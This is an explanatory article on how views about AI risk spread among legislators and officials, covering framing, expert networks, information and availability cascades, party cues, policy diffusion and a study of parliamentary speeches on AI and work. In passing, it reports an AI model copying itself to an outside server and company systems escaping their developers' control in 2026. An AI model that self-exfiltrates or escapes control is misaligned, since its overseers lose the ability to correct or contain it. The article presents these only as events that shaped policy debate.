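# How views on AI risk spread among legislators and senior officials

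## What it means for a view on AI to spread among officials

Most of the people who decide how governments regulate and fund artificial intelligence (AI) do not work on it themselves. National and state legislators write the laws, heads of government and ministers set priorities and budgets, and senior civil servants turn those laws and priorities into rules. Staff members read the material, draft speeches and often decide which outsiders get a meeting. When a view about the dangers or promise of AI spreads among these people, it can change laws and public spending.

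In an early example from Britain, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, listed AI's dangers, cited the £100 million that the government had already invested in a taskforce, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. In January 2026, under a new policy of President Trump's, the US Commerce Department began to weigh each application for a license to sell certain advanced AI chips to China instead of presuming it would refuse. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, put the likely ceiling on sales at nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese factories would make that year. In 2025, Congress debated whether to stop state legislators from regulating AI for a decade, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

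Few of these officials have time to study the subject. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a committee's senior Democrat, who was not named and wanted Congress to set up a special AI committee. The lawmaker said it "would be a waste" to have the office's own staff learn about AI extensively when such a committee could "do that work for me." This division of labor is reasonable, but it also means that a small number of people can supply the views of hundreds.

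A view spreads when an official takes it up because of somebody else, such as a colleague, witness, adviser or party leader. Similar wording is only a clue that this has happened, since two people can read the same evidence and reach the same conclusion separately. Occasionally the path is visible. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced a bill to make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs. Axios (2025), in *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, reported that the senators cited a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In the release from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025), Hawley gave the same unemployment range and timeframe but credited them to "experts." The senators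 cited other forecasts as well, so the plural may be fair. Seven months later, Rep. Steven Horsford's office (2026), in *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, announced a House bill with the same name as the senators' bill.

### Belief, position and action

The word "view" covers three things that people easily confuse. A private belief is what an official thinks. A public position is what the official says or signs publicly, which may differ from the belief. Action is what the official does with the powers of the office, such as sponsoring a bill, casting a vote, putting a bill on the calendar, issuing a rule or funding an institute.

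Officials' public positions on AI risk can differ from their private beliefs, even during an alarm. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone, dozens of members of Congress publicly called for urgent action. The unnamed Democrat who wanted a special committee said of the researcher, "I think he's wrong." The remark was published because Solender let the lawmaker speak anonymously. Nobody knows how many colleagues shared that doubt, or how many shared the researcher's fear and kept quiet.

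Officials' positions and actions differ more often, and more visibly. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders's office described as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Announcing a bill is still taking a position. Introducing one goes further, though often not much further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, first introduced in September 2024, never got out of committee in that session, and its sponsors had to start again in December 2025 (Government Executive, 2025). A vote carries more weight. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rivals. Even a vote doesn't show a member's reasons, which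 can include conviction, loyalty to the chair, or a promise of help with something else.

Researchers mostly study officials' public positions because these are plentiful and recorded, while beliefs go unrecorded and votes on AI are still few. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered statements by officials and experts in both countries, and acknowledged that the collection does not reveal what policymakers discuss in private. They also looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so the collection shows that senior people in Washington and Beijing had voiced such worries by 2024, but not how common the worries were.

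### Frames

A **frame** is a way of describing an issue that selects what the problem is and what should be done about it. Entman's *Framing* (1993), the usual reference, describes framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them easier for an audience to notice and remember. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgment and recommends a remedy, though many texts include only some of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as the moral fault, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

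Wording of this kind can change choices even when the facts are the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Among those told that the first program would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. Among those told that 400 people would die under the same program, 22 percent chose it. Frames can also influence choices by leaving options out. Entman observes that before the Gulf War, American leaders debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, with war likely later, and negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait dropped out of the discussion. Describing AI policy as a race has a similar effect, because a race has a winner and a loser, which makes an agreement to slow down hard to picture.

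Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone who heard it, and this caution applies to nearly everything written about officials and AI. Researchers nonetheless use his definition to measure speech. In *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025), they gave it to a language model and asked whether individual sentences from parliamentary speeches on AI contained a frame.

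Officials in the United States and Britain tend to describe AI risk in a few recurring ways. The most dramatic is **existential risk from AI**, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness that his testimony presented superintelligence as "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now," Transformer reported.

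**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and **superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds them. Officials do not use either term consistently. In 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators acknowledged that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI is and asked committees to define it, in a passage that Wasil and Durgin reprint. The press release for the Sanders and Casar proposal describes a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence." *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the accompanying summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines the banned systems as those that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would also ban AGI, which a colleague who endorses a ban on superintelligence may not know.

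The race with China has the widest support of any frame for AI in Washington. "America must win the AI arms race," said Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in the committee's release *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Hawley uses the jobs frame in the layoffs bill: "Artificial intelligence is already replacing American workers."

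Other officials talk about harms that AI systems do to people now. Representative Yvette Clarke, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, wanted Black Americans to be able to trust that "we will not be denied on the basis of algorithmic bias" when applying for a loan or a job (TheGrio, 2025, *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans*). Officials who raise discrimination often raise surveillance too. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez complained in March 2026 that the immigration agency ICE had begun to "partner with AI companies to surveil Americans," and in the same sentence raised child safety, citing "sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children" (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*). Officials who mainly want more AI talk about economic growth, as do some who also worry about AI. Sunak promised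 "new opportunities for economic growth" shortly before quoting a warning about extinction.

Officials who share a frame can still support different policies. In January 2026, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, argued that the United States would do better in its contest with China if Chinese AI ran on American chips, because a ban would push China to build its own. Mast wanted to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands altogether. Both were on the Republican side and wanted American dominance. Mast took the frame for granted during the committee's debate, saying "we all agree that we are in an AI arms race" (Axios, 2026, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*). A Republican colleague insisted that the bill carried out President Trump's own plan, while Trump's adviser was pushing back on it. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, saw the race as a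 reason to regulate, arguing that in competing with China "we cannot abandon the principles of America."

Officials who cite the risk of losing control of AI have proposed policies at least as far apart. Sunak said in 2023 that humanity could, in the most extreme and unlikely case, lose control of AI completely, and then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate." Sanders and Casar, citing the same risk, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has written the rules, and prison terms of up to 20 years. This comparison is weaker evidence than the chip dispute because three years separate the two positions. Sanders's office pointed to incidents from the summer of 2026 in which companies' own systems had escaped their control, and Sunak had no such incidents to respond to.

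Because people who agree on a diagnosis can support different remedies, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) codes the two separately in its study of what members of 33 parliaments say about AI and work. One set of codes records whether a speaker treats AI as a threat or an opportunity. Another records the response the speaker supports: enabling adoption, regulating or restricting it, training workers, or compensating those who lose out. Parties of every family call for training at similar rates, but some want it to speed up adoption and others want it to help workers cope.

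One official can also hold several frames at once. Sunak's speech covered biological weapons, child sexual abuse, loss of control, hospital diagnosis and productivity. Sanders released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, proposed a moratorium on new data centers with Ocasio-Cortez a few months later, and by September 2026 was talking about the future of humanity. Hawley, co-author of the layoffs bill, was by then pressing Senate leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). This makes spread hard to measure, because a senator who used to talk about jobs and starts talking about extinction may have changed their mind, or may have held both views for years and chosen the one getting attention at the time.

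### From 2017 to 2026

The oldest concern in this history is competition with China. From Trump's first term, which began in 2017, through the Biden administration, a central aim of American technology policy was to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. Extreme risks became prominent in 2023, when Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described them to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and when 29 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. In 2024 senators asked for a definition of AGI and, in a separate framework, warned that AI could help people build biological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 the White House, in *America's AI Action Plan*, announced "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence," and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial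 Intelligence Action Plan*, identified the rival as China. The layoffs bill and the renewed civil rights bill came later that year. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sell China much more powerful chips, and the House committee's 42–2 vote came the next month. On September 3, 2026, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Days later a warning from inside Anthropic caused alarm in Congress, while Trump remained "all gas, no brakes," according to Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*.

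Speeches and hearing transcripts can show when officials took a public position and in what order. Confidential surveys come closer to showing what officials believe, and experiments can test what changes their answers or behavior. Comparing the texts of bills can reveal that one legislature copied another. Records of briefings and meetings show who had the chance to persuade an official, but seldom whether they succeeded.

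## Theories of why officials come to agree

Suppose forty legislators begin, within a month, to warn that AI systems could escape human control. They may have reacted to the same event, heard from the same advisers, copied one another, or followed their party leaders. Social scientists developed these explanations mostly by studying other subjects, including whaling, toxic waste, smoking bans and the choice between two restaurants. Which explanation applies to AI determines how much more evidence forty warnings provide than one.

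### Shared evidence

Legislators who have never met can each become worried after reading the same accident report. None of them has persuaded the others, and if many careful readers react alike, that is some evidence that the report is worrying. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrast this with opinion spreading from person to person. If everyone responded to new information in the same way, they would expect "a sudden collective shift by independent actors."

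People who study how laws spread similarly distinguish convergence, the degree to which different states' policies become more alike, from diffusion, in which one government's choice affects another's (Gilardi 2016). Two states that regulate the same chemical after separate spills have converged, but neither has influenced the other.

This explanation only partly fits AI. Officials can learn from the same events, but they usually need someone to interpret the evidence. A legislator who reads that a model copied itself to an outside server has to ask someone whether that is alarming or routine. Human extinction, the largest danger under discussion, has not happened, so officials can only judge forecasts and arguments about it.

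### Shared briefers

The political scientist Peter Haas studied the specialists whom governments consult on technical problems. Haas (1992) defines an **epistemic community** as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project to which they apply their skills.

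Haas argues that specialists gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis or a failed policy unsettles them, and then they look for advice. The specialists explain what caused the problem and what each response would probably do. Their advice can change what officials see as their own interests, and it can rule out some options by showing that they will not work. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, where their views outlast the crisis. Officials in one country may then persuade officials in another. Haas and the other contributors to the journal issue traced parts of this process in negotiations over the ozone layer, whaling, food aid and nuclear weapons.

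Officials also consult experts for reasons other than learning. Some want support for a decision they have already made, and some want somebody to blame if it goes wrong. A meeting with an expert shortly before a speech therefore doesn't show that the expert changed the speaker's mind. Haas adds that advisers brought in for political reasons sometimes steer policy toward goals the officials never had.

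Lobbyists also supply officials with information, so Haas needed a way to distinguish them from epistemic communities. He argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, while an interest group would not. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists who worked for a company held to their scientific conclusions even when these conflicted with its immediate economic needs. In the whaling case, the whale scientists were distinct from both the industry's managers and the environmentalists who lobbied against them.

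A **briefing network** is the advisers, fellows, advocates, company staff and witnesses who supply officials with information on an issue. It may include an epistemic community but is usually wider. Haas classes groups with common interests but a disputed knowledge base as interest groups, social movements or bureaucratic coalitions. By that standard, the people who warn legislators that AI could cause extinction probably look more like a movement with many experts, because AI researchers still disagree about how likely extinction is. Researchers who test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack come closer to an epistemic community, since they can agree on what would count as success.

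Haas himself described limits to the theory. He was interested in how much influence experts have and did not assume that their advice was correct. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and temporary at best. Where experts split into factions, officials tended to settle the matter politically. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later researchers had looked only at groups of scientists, one case at a time. A single case makes it hard to know what officials would have decided without the experts. Haas's contributors tried to address this by comparing policymakers before and after an expert group became active, and by comparing countries where the group was active and where it was not.

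Briefers need not agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American specialists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against shared rivals. Two legislators briefed by different members of one network could therefore take away the same main message but different details.

If ten officials would repeat a source's warning whether or not it was true, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one official's warning. Suppose a source that is right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions tells ten officials that a danger is real, and all ten repeat it. The **likelihood ratio** measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The source would report the danger 70 percent of the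 time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not, so the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The ratio is the same for ten officials as for one, because the other nine only repeat the same report.

Now suppose that each official consulted a different source, equally reliable, and that the sources' errors are unrelated. The ratios multiply, and the ten officials supply (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. The effect on an outside observer depends on what the observer believed beforehand:

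| Independent sources behind ten officials | Likelihood ratio | Observer who began at 1% | Observer who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 84% |
| 5 | 69 | 41% | 98.6% |
| 10 | about 4,800 | 98% | 99.98% |

When officials repeat what they have heard, an observer should count the sources rather than the officials. Most cases fall between a single shared source and fully independent ones, because officials hear from several briefers who may have read the same papers. Some officials also check what they hear. Their agreement adds some evidence beyond the source's word if they would have kept quiet on finding a flaw.

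### Copying, and why sensible people do it

Officials can also take their views from each other. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed mathematically that this can mislead a whole group even when every member reasons correctly and nobody feels pressure to conform. The second paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describes an **information cascade** as a situation in which a person who has seen what others chose does best to follow them, whatever his or her own information suggests.

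Their basic model applies easily to a legislature. Members must decide whether some danger from AI is serious, and at first the chances are even. Each member privately receives a hint, perhaps from a constituent or a former colleague, that is right two times in three. Members then announce their positions one at a time, seeing the earlier positions but not the hints behind them. A member whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

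Ana speaks first and has only her own hint, so she follows it. Ben can work out Ana's hint from her position. If his own hint agrees, he takes the same position. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carla speaks next. If Ana and Ben disagreed, she learns nothing from their positions and, like Ana, relies on her own hint. If they agreed, she joins them even when her own hint points the other way. Carla can infer Ana's hint from her position. Ben's position is weaker evidence, because he would have contradicted Ana half the time if his hint had differed, but the two positions together outweigh Carla's single hint. Since she would have joined them whatever her hint was, her position gives Dev, who speaks after her, no further evidence. He therefore joins them too, as does everyone after him.

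The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer follows from what Ana and Ben do:

- Ana is right with probability 2/3. Ben then agrees with her if his hint is right (2/3) or if it is wrong and the coin favors her (1/6), a total of 5/6. They are both right with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9.
- Ana is wrong with probability 1/3. Ben then joins her if his hint is wrong (1/3) or if it is right and the coin favors her (1/3), a total of 2/3. They are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.
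- They disagree with probability 2/9, and the process starts again with the next two members.

The process ends only when two members agree, so the chance of a wrong cascade is 2/9 divided by (5/9 + 2/9), which is 2/7, or about 29 percent. If each hint is right with probability p, the chance is (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. Even when hints are right 90 percent of the time, the whole group ends up wrong about 6 percent of the time.

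Cascades also start quickly. If hints are right two times in three, the chance that no cascade has started after ten members have spoken is (2/9)^5, or about 1 in 1,800. On average, fewer than three members have spoken by the time one starts.

A legislature of 100 that falls into a cascade does little better than one member acting on one hint, who is wrong a third of the time. If the members instead wrote down their hints and counted them, the majority would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Together the members have the information that would correct the mistake, but they keep it to themselves once they begin to follow one another.

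Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with 100 diners and two neighboring restaurants. The general impression is that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, 51 percent to 49. Ninety-nine diners have private tips that favor B, but the one whose tip favors A arrives first and goes there. The second diner's tip cancels hers out, so he relies on the general impression and also chooses A, and the rest follow. If he had followed his own tip to B, the others would have learned from his choice. Banerjee calls this loss to others the "herd externality." He shows that people who did not yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. Committee members would get the same benefit by writing down their views before hearing from colleagues.

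Copying is still reasonable for the person who does it. By taking Ana's and Ben's positions into account, Carla raises her chance of being right from 67 percent to 70 percent. The gain is larger when the colleague knows more. If a member's own hints are right two times in three and a colleague is right four times in five, the colleague will be right in two out of three of their disagreements, so an overworked legislator has good reason to follow the chamber's one computer scientist.

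Deferring to a better-informed person can leave a group with less information to act on. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person to act is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else immediately follows, and the group's decision rests on one person's information. If the first person is slightly worse informed, the second relies on their own information, and those who act later can learn from both. An expert therefore helps a legislature most by speaking late, or by explaining the reasons as well as the conclusion.

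An information cascade is also easy to break. After Ana and Ben agree, the odds that they are right are 5 to 2, and those odds stay the same whether three members or three hundred have joined. An opposing public report that is right only about 56 percent of the time, less often than any member's private hint, is then enough for members with doubts to start acting on them again. Regular public evidence therefore makes a correct cascade more likely. In one set of calculations, with hints that were right 75 percent of the time, a group of 1,000 ended in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. Ten public reports spread among the thousand decisions raised that to 98 percent.

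The 2/7 figure comes from the model and does not estimate how often real legislatures err. Legislators explain themselves, question witnesses and change position more than once. If members could see each other's hints as well as positions, a long enough run of contrary hints would reverse the group's position. Bikhchandani and colleagues also expect cascades to start later, and less often, when people want different things. For example, a legislator from a district with many data centers may have reasons for her vote that do not apply elsewhere.

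Real cascades are hard to identify, but they should produce different habits in groups that have the same facts. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the removal of children's tonsils, which many doctors did routinely without support from controlled studies. In the late 1960s and 1970s, it was six times more common in New England than in Sweden.

### Alarm that feeds on itself

Unlike the members in that model, who want only to be right, politicians also want approval. Kuran and Sunstein describe an **availability cascade**, a self-reinforcing rise in concern in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible and makes doubting it more likely to draw disapproval. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A dramatic event starts the process. As more people talk about it, examples come to mind more easily,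 so more people worry and talk.

Two motives keep an alarm going. Some people have little information of their own and take other people's worry as evidence, while others hide what they think because agreeing is safer. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump, where they think public fear went well beyond the evidence. An official who privately thought such a site harmless might still make worried speeches and back expensive measures to avoid seeming callous. Some officials would do this before anyone had criticized them, in case opinion turned. Keeping quiet also saves effort, because only doubters have to explain themselves during an alarm.

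Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They may work for companies, charities, news outlets or governments, and their motives may be selfish or generous. They can succeed with few allies, because hearing one person repeat a claim can make it seem more credible, much as hearing it from several people does.

Observers can't easily tell whether someone has conformed to learn or to fit in. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people matched a line against three others while actors around them all gave an obviously wrong answer. About a third of the subjects gave wrong answers too, and far fewer did so once one actor disagreed with the others. Kuran and Sunstein cite the result as evidence that other people's insincere answers can strongly affect behavior. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the subjects may also have been treating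 the others' answers as information.

Why officials agree affects how long an alarm lasts. When they are trying to learn from one another, the resulting cascade rests on little evidence, and modest news can reverse it. Social pressure usually grows stronger as more people join, and it can hide a great deal of doubt.

An alarm that spreads by cascade may still be correct. Kuran and Sunstein believe the public overreacted in the three episodes they examine most closely, so those cases aren't a fair sample of cascades. They say that campaigns to spread alarm can do good by forcing attention to neglected problems, and they list the struggle for Black civil rights among the movements that spread through cascades. They also note that the same process can lead most people to dismiss a grave risk, so officials could reassure one another about AI as easily as they could frighten one another.

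### Cues from party leaders

Party loyalty can produce agreement without much persuasion. When a president, party leader or committee chair takes a position, members adopt it because they trust the leader's aims or need the leader's help with committee seats, floor time or campaign money. **Cue-taking** means adopting a position because a trusted colleague or party leader holds it, without weighing the evidence oneself. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the term had earlier been applied to American presidential primaries, where voters in later states supposedly reasoned that "25,000 solid New Hampshirites (probably) can't be too far wrong."

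**Party sorting** is the process by which positions on an issue come to match party membership. If the leaders of two parties disagree about AI and their members follow them, the parties will move apart even if everyone has seen the same evidence. Kuran and Sunstein's account helps explain why leaders have this influence. A high official's opinion puts more pressure on others than a clerk's because the official can grant or refuse favors.

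Parties can also come to disagree about AI risk even if their leaders never mention it. Kuran and Sunstein point out that people trust selectively, with some doubting whatever the government claims and others doubting whatever a company claims. An alarm can therefore spread through one group and barely affect another. Republicans and Democrats who trust different briefers would come to hold different views.

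Agreement between the parties doesn't prove that their members judged independently, since two party leaders who agree will bring their members along. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip export bill almost unanimously, its Republicans were not following the White House, but they may have been following their chairman, who had introduced the bill.

Agreement that comes from party loyalty is weak evidence about AI risk. If members would have backed their leader's position whether or not the danger was real, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence, however many of them agree. The leader's own judgment may still be some evidence, particularly if the leader's staff have studied the question.

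### How policies spread between governments

Political scientists have had more success in separating these influences for laws than for opinions, because a law is adopted at a particular time and place. **Policy diffusion** occurs when the adoption or proposal of a policy in one jurisdiction makes its adoption elsewhere more or less likely. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) looked for four mechanisms by examining when the 675 largest American cities adopted three kinds of antismoking law between 1975 and 2000.

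Learning means that officials adopt a policy because they have seen it succeed elsewhere. Competition means that they consider whether a policy will help or hurt them relative to their neighbors, as when a city fears that smokers will drive to restaurants in the next town. Imitation means copying another government in order to resemble it. Coercion means that a more powerful government forces or blocks the choice. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone else touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

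"The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion," a study of antismoking laws in US cities, measures each mechanism separately. For learning, it uses the share of a state's population already living under local antismoking laws. For competition, it takes the number of people in cities within ten miles that had no such law and divides it by the city's own population. For imitation, it uses whether the nearest larger city had acted. For coercion, it uses whether the state had passed its own law or had barred cities from passing theirs.

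All four mechanisms had an effect. The effect of imitation faded quickly, as Shipan and Volden had predicted, because officials who want to look like a leading city have no reason to wait for results. The effect of learning lasted longer. Larger cities learned more from others, worried less about losing business, and imitated less. If legislatures behave like cities, small ones with few staff should be the most likely to copy an AI law without examining it.

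The method is harder to apply to AI. Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn, and they defend this because antismoking laws turned out to work and cities rarely repealed them. Governments have little comparable evidence about AI laws. A state that copies another's AI bill a few months after it passes may have learned how to pass such a bill, but it has had little chance to learn whether the law works.

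Coercion can also produce a burst of activity that looks like a change of mind. Shipan and Volden mention that North Carolina gave local governments three months to act before a state law blocked new local smoking rules. Local governments passed 89 such rules in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before. Proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI could have the same effect, and the number of state AI bills would then partly reflect a rush to beat a deadline.

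Ways of framing an issue can spread along with laws. *Policy Diffusion*, another study of American smoking restrictions, found that adoptions by the states a given state tends to follow helped predict some of the ways people in that state described the issue, even after controlling for many other influences. This suggests that officials pick up each other's descriptions of a problem before they decide what to do about it, though the finding does not show what caused those descriptions.

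### What each explanation predicts

In its pure form, each explanation would leave a different pattern in the public record.

| | Timing | Wording | Who moves first | Party pattern | If the messenger is discredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared evidence** | Many officials move at about the same time after an event | Same facts, in varied words | Those closest to the event or best able to judge it | Small gap, unless the parties value the things at stake differently | Little change, because the evidence doesn't depend on one person |
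| **Shared briefers** | Clusters soon after briefings, visits or hearings | The same examples, figures and mistakes | Officials with the most contact with the network | Follows whoever received briefings | Everyone who relied on that source weakens together |
| **Copying** | One after another, gathering speed, with possible sudden reversals | A colleague's phrase, with little detail behind it | Visible or trusted colleagues, who may not know most | Crosses party lines where colleagues trust each other | Quick collapse if people copied to learn; slower if they feared disapproval |
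| **Party cues** | Soon after a leader speaks, and again if the leader changes position | Party slogans, different on each side | Presidents, party leaders and committee chairs | Wide gap, unless the leaders agree | Depends on whether the leader stands by the messenger |

In real episodes, these patterns occur together. A dramatic event can supply evidence, send officials to their advisers, start a cascade and prompt party leaders to speak, all within a few days, so a rush of statements afterward is consistent with every row of the table. In principle, officials who learn separately change their views at the same time, while those who copy do so one after another, but separate learning can also look like copying because news reaches officials at different times and some are more cautious than others.

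Shared wording also doesn't show how a view spread. Two members may use an identical phrase because they met the same advocate, because one heard the other, because their party circulated it, or because it was in a headline. A shared mistake is better evidence. If several members repeat the same wrong figure, they almost certainly got it, directly or indirectly, from one source, though that source could be a briefing or a colleague's speech.

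The order in which officials state their views does not by itself show why they came to agree. Committee chairs and members with technical training tend to hear from briefers early, are better placed to judge new evidence, and have colleagues who watch what they do. If such a member speaks first and others later agree, the others may have been persuaded by the same evidence or the same briefers, or they may have copied the member.

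Seeing whether officials drop a view when its messenger is discredited would be a more revealing test, but the result is rarely clear. Officials dislike retracting warnings in public, so they may keep repeating a view in speeches after the reason for it has gone. A member who first copied a position may also have since found better evidence for it, which makes it reasonable to keep. In September 2026, many members of Congress responded with alarm within days of a warning from a man with inside knowledge of an AI company. Any of the four explanations could account for that speed.

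Comparing officials who differ in only one respect gives better evidence of why they come to agree. If members of the same party saw the same news but only some attended a briefing, the briefing could explain a later difference in their views, though those who chose to attend may already have been worried. Field experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators learn that a colleague supports a bill.

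## Speeches in parliaments

Most parliaments publish what their members say in debate. Researchers compile these records into a **corpus**, a large, searchable collection of texts, so that they can compare thousands of speakers. In September 2026 Chueri and Törnberg published a study of 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They examined only what members said about AI and work, so their findings cover a speech about extinction, weapons or the race with China only if it also dealt with jobs.

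### Turning transcripts into data

Public records of parliamentary debates can be hard to analyze because their formats differ. One parliament may supply a structured data feed that names each speaker, while another posts PDF files. *Open Political Corpora* (2025), by the developers of PoliCorp, a search platform for parliamentary debates, attributes the slow progress of quantitative research to a lack of standard machine-readable labels. Chueri and Törnberg had to write separate software for each country's records. They combined the speeches into one table, with a row for each speech and columns for the country, date, debate, speaker, party and text. They left out procedural remarks and anything said from the chair. They also concentrated on floor debates in lower houses, so the corpus misses committee work and the speeches of US senators such as Sanders and Hawley.

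The researchers assigned each speaker to the party he or she belonged to on the day of the speech. They grouped the parties into seven families, from radical left to radical right, and left out any party they could not place with confidence. Speakers from these seven families gave 85.5 percent of the speeches on AI and work.

To find those speeches, the researchers first used word lists in many languages to pick out anything that might concern AI or automation, which yielded 19,411 candidates. They kept the lists broad because they could discard false matches later but could not recover speeches the lists had missed. They then used a preview version of Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to select the candidates that connected the technology to jobs, skills, wages, productivity or control over workers. That left 5,317, or about one speech in every 285.

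The same model coded the frames, recording up to two diagnoses (threat or opportunity) and up to two responses for each speech. In Canada in 2025, for example, a Liberal linked public investment in AI to high-value future jobs, which counted as enablement, and a New Democrat linked the replacement of workers to employment insurance, which counted as compensation. The model had to base each code on an explicit claim in the original language, and the researchers did not tell it the speaker's party or their own hypotheses. A coder who knows that a speech came from a radical-left party might read a threat into an ambiguous sentence. Hiding the party reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because speakers often reveal their politics.

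Chueri and Törnberg checked the model against 728 human-coded observations. On 538 speeches labeled by the lead human coder, the model agreed 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. Two coders who both reject most speeches will often agree by luck, so researchers also report **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

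Kappa was 0.947, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model found 95.7 percent of the speeches the human had marked as relevant, and 96.9 percent of the speeches it picked were correct. For frames, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines these two measures into one number with a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.893 on diagnoses and 0.878 on responses.

A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent and kappa to 0.679, while the F1 score for responses was 0.828. Errors of this size are too small to produce the largest differences between parties, but they could obscure small ones. High agreement shows only that the model applied the categories as the researchers did. Another team might have drawn the categories differently, for instance by separating copyright from the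 regulation of work.

Raw percentages would still mislead, because members in some countries are gloomier about AI whatever their party. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to each party's speeches in each year:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + year + party family + country + individual party

Here p is the probability that a speech contains a given frame. The country term accounts for national mood, and the individual-party term keeps one unusual party from distorting the estimate for its party family. The family term estimates how much more often greens, for example, use a frame than conservatives do, after adjusting for the other influences.

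### What members said about AI and work

AI is a growing subject in parliaments but still a minor one. Speeches flagged as possibly about AI rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026, and the share of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches on AI and work therefore rose from about 0.2 to about 0.6 percent of all speeches.

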